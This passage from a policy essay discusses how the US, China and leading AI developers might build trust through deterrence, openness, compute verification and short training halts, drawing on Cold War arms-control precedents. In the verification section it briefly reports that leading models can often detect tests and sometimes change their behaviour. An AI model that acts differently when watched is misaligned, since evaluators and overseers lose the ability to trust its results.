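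Patell and Guest's most interesting idea is to put computer chips in escrow, with a third party holding them as security. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. With an ordinary deposit, an aggressive government could behave well until it got its money back and then attack. Chips avoid this problem because they could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans went on using them. But an aggressive United States might recover the chips by force, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any such arrangement today.

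### What Washington could do now

The government could start with more ordinary measures. AI developers could include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their published model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and write rules for its own use of AI. It could also let more members of Congress see secret weapons programmes that rely on AI.

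Congress could pass a law giving itself a say before the United States attacks anyone. This looks like one of the better signals, because foreign governments can read American laws and a president cannot repeal them alone. But the wording would matter. Patell and Guest point out that a 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert action is another gap, since a president can delay telling the intelligence committees about it.

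Some of these steps could alarm the rival they are meant to reassure. If the Pentagon suddenly promised to use AI-designed weapons only in self-defence, other governments might conclude that it would soon have such weapons. Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several measures, since none available now would be enough alone.

### The case for deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja do not think this kind of trust is possible. "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", they write in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a country can usually live with a rival's military advantage, but that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it would probably dominate all others. For example, they write, American assurances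 of peaceful use would not comfort Russia.

Some would rather rely on deterrence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a version in which countries keep each other's AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage it. This is stable only if each country can see its rivals' projects and could damage them. Both conditions probably hold while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that China would probably notice steady American progress before it was too late, but might not notice a sudden jump in time. Barnett and Scher think such threats carry a high risk of war, and would prefer governments to build the means to halt AI development together.

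Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about a rival that already has superintelligence. Patell and Guest largely concede this, accepting that their measures would probably not be enough if a rival was sure that the United States would get a decisive advantage and want to use it. But they object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a country could build trust deliberately. The disagreement therefore depends on how certain rivals are. While rivals are still unsure, partial trust can help, because a modest change in belief can be enough to prevent an attack.

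Deterrence also requires some openness. A country that hides its AI projects makes its rivals fear the worst and gives them less chance to respond in time. Letting rivals see more could therefore help under either theory, although it would also show them what to sabotage.

### When rivals respond

Bidgood and Revill, writing for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), compared the initiatives of 1969, 1985 and 1991 and drew eight conclusions. They warned that three cases cannot prove a general rule. The table compares their conclusions with the situation in AI.

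| Conclusion from the three cases | AI rivals in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| States often act alone because a problem is urgent or joint action is out of reach | Similar: competition law limits what companies may agree, and governments have agreed to little beyond talks |
| Rivals are hard to convince that a step is sincere | Similar: Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering |
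| The way a leader announces a step affects how a rival reads it | Similar: a public essay can look like marketing |
| Responses often come late or take an unexpected form | More dangerous, because the technology changes so fast |
| Initiatives do better once weapons development has levelled off | Unfavourable: AI is improving rapidly |
| Domestic politics and budgets affect both the step and the response | Mixed: companies need to please investors, but many of their employees want a slower pace |
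| Some trust has to exist already | Weak between Washington and Beijing, which are restricting each other's technology |
| Leaders' experience and style matter | Unclear, though Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 |

The conclusion about levelling off is the most discouraging for AI. In 1985 only the Soviet nuclear build-up was ending, but by 1991 the American one was largely over too. The Soviet Union had no new long-range missiles or bombers in development, and Gorbachev responded to Bush within days. A government that has nearly finished its build-up gives up less by stopping and has less reason to worry about falling behind while it waits for its rival to respond.

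This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bidgood and Revill say of 1991 that it remains unclear how far the state of weapons development influenced the initiatives, and improved relations and the Soviet collapse could explain the quick response equally well. The biological weapons case does fit their conclusion, but in a worrying way. The American programme had reached a natural stopping point by 1969, while genetic engineering was about to revive the Soviet one, and the Soviet Union agreed to stop but secretly carried on. An AI developer that has fallen behind and sees a promising new technique might do the same.

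The study recommends steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because easy ones look insincere. But a state whose weapons development has levelled off can usually stop with little sacrifice, as Bush did in 1991. A halt during rapid growth would be a much stronger signal, but the state would have to give up much more.

Bidgood and Revill advise acting when both sides are at a similar stage of development. The leading American AI companies are closer to each other in development than the United States and China are, so an initiative between companies may have better prospects. Waiting for AI progress to level off could delay the first step until after the most dangerous period.

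### The price of waiting

METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a rival keeps to that pace while the initiator makes no progress, the rival's task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) after *t* months.

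| Time standing still | Rival's growth | A comparable period |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | About 5% | Gorbachev's response to Bush in 1991 |
| 14 days | About 9% | Anthropic's wait before using a new model in AI research |
| 6 weeks | About 30% | Anthropic's delay in training its next model |
| 6 months | A factor of about 3 | China's response to the 2024 invitation on nuclear weapons |
| 19 months | A factor of about 39 | The Soviet test moratorium that began in 1985 |

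Gorbachev could wait 19 months because warheads were improving slowly. An AI developer that waited that long might have little left to bargain with. Osgood's advice to persist for a considerable time therefore needs changing for any step that stops progress.

The factor of 39 is only a rough guide. A model that can handle tasks 39 times as long is not 39 times as useful, and METR's trend describes the whole field, so a particular rival could be faster or slower. A developer that restarts may also catch up quickly by copying what others have learned. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that such a short-lived lead does not justify abandoning safety. These figures come from an index published in early 2025, but the argument would still apply wherever followers can copy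 leaders.

A developer that halted its work might never catch up if AI had begun to speed up AI research so much that a small lead grew by itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think early stages of this may already be visible, since AI agents do so much of the programming in AI research. Developers therefore can't be sure how far a long halt would set them back, and fear of that setback is enough to stop most of them from trying one.

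### Steps that don't stop progress

Steps that increase openness avoid most of this setback. If publishing safety tests and hosting outside evaluators slowed a developer by 5%, the developer would be nine days behind after six months, or about 6% on METR's measure. After 19 months it would be 29 days behind, or about 20%. It could wait for a slow response and try several different steps in the meantime, as Osgood wanted.

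Openness has other dangers. A developer cannot undo a disclosure the way it can end a halt. Test results may show a rival which abilities to pursue, and evaluators who work inside a company may see valuable methods. A developer that reveals a large lead could also frighten its rivals into racing harder. The party that is behind usually learns more from an exchange, so a rival may take part for reasons unrelated to restraint.

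Safety research may be the easiest thing to share. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues think such sharing would also signal cooperative intentions. The signal would be weak, because even a government that hoped to dominate its rival would not want that rival to cause a disaster that killed everyone. But sharing would be worthwhile even if the recipient gave nothing in return. The main difficulty is that a method for making AI obey its operators can also make it more useful to them, including for military purposes.

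### Proof without a treaty

Letting outsiders see a weapon does not always reassure a rival. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile that the United States accused it of building in violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The arms control researcher Dmitry Stefanovich writes in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that the United States and most other NATO governments seemingly ignored the display. They could suspect that Russia would show only what suited it.

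In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) propose a stricter form of demonstrative verification to deal with this problem. A state would define exactly what it had promised and publish a formal procedure for proving that it had complied. According to *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025), the proof should rest on open data instead of intelligence estimates, and independent observers might take part.

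In one example, a state promises to limit the number of missiles in its silos. It would make an encrypted declaration about the silos, and a public source of random numbers would help select which one it had to show, so the state would not choose. Anyone with satellite images could see whether that silo was empty, so the rival would not have to accept an invitation. For warheads in storage, the state could block the entrance with barriers and reflectors that satellites can see, so outsiders would notice if anyone moved them.

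Sometimes other evidence is enough. Patton and Podvig are confident that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships because its military planning and purchasing are so open. They are less confident about Russia. Russia still runs plants that once made uranium for weapons, but it already has so much of this uranium that it has little reason to make more.

Large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could publish an encrypted record of what each of its computing clusters was doing and let independent evaluators inspect a random selection. If a fifth of the clusters were secretly training a forbidden model, a single check would miss this 80% of the time, but ten independent checks would all miss it only about 11% of the time. The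 checks would cover only clusters in the record, so a secret data centre or chips rented under another name could escape them.

Software is much harder to verify because anyone who has a copy can make another. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code that changes if someone alters the model. Evaluators can then confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, but not that the developer has no better model elsewhere. Patell and Guest note that a rival would need to be sure of both. The tests may also mislead, since Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can often detect a test and sometimes change their behaviour.

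A developer that wants to prove it has stopped training new models should offer evidence about chips. It can show that the chips it has listed were idle or doing other work, but it cannot show that nobody is training a new model anywhere.

### A possible sequence

The sequence below is the author's own example of how two leading developers might apply these ideas. It begins with openness and ends with a short halt.

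| The initiator's step | Cost | What the rival can see | Response that would justify the next step | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish every result from danger tests on a released model, with the methods | Staff time and some embarrassment | Everything, since it can repeat the tests | Similar results for one of its own models | After two releases without a response, try a different step of the same size |
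| 2. Give away a working safety tool, such as software for monitoring AI agents | A small commercial advantage | Whether the tool works | It reports on using the tool or shares one of its own | Keep back anything that would make models much more capable |
| 3. Let outside evaluators, including one the rival chooses, examine the strongest unreleased model for six months | A risk of leaks and perhaps 5% of research time | The evaluators' published findings | The same access to its own strongest model | Remove anyone who leaks, and end after six months unless the rival has matched it |
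| 4. Declare how each computing cluster is used and allow random checks for six months | Rivals learn how much computing power it has | The results of the checks | Random checks of its own clusters | End after six months unless the rival has matched it |
| 5. Stop training new models and using the newest one for AI research for 14 days | About 9% on METR's measure | Idle or reassigned chips, through the checks | A halt of the same length, with checks, within a month | Restart on day 15, and try 30 days only after the rival has halted too |

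The initiator completes each step it has announced, as Osgood advised, but it does not keep repeating one that requires a large sacrifice. The checks in step 4 come before the halt because a rival has little reason to believe in a halt it cannot verify. If openness slowed the initiator by 5% for a year and the rival then ignored the halt, the initiator would lose about 32 days. That is a significant loss, but a leading developer could probably survive it.

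The biggest weakness of this sequence is the time it takes. If the first four steps took a year, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, would grow about tenfold before either developer stopped for a day. Both would then have much more dangerous systems, even though neither had fallen behind. The initiator could save months by taking the first three steps together, but its rival would have less chance to respond to each one.

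The jump to step 5 is also large, and Kydd's model implies that large jumps should be avoided. An exploitative rival could publish its tests, welcome evaluators and then race during the 14 days. The random checks would reveal this afterwards, so it could probably do this only once.

Anthropic has already tried parts of steps 3 and 5, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer to evaluators. Neither company has announced anything like step 4, which would let a rival check a delay without relying entirely on what evaluators happen to see. Publishing the conditions in the table would carry the antitrust risk described earlier, but if the initiator didn't publish them, the rival would have to guess what response it wanted.

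The United States and China could use the first two steps with few changes. The third would be much harder, since neither would want the other's experts inside its best laboratories, but evaluators from another country might be acceptable to both. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, similarly suggests that countries outside the rival blocs should take the lead. He thinks Moscow and Beijing resist even sensible proposals when Washington makes them.

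Step 4 would be particularly difficult for China. An honest declaration would have to include the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which the United States restricted in November 2026, and so would show Washington which chips to cut off next.
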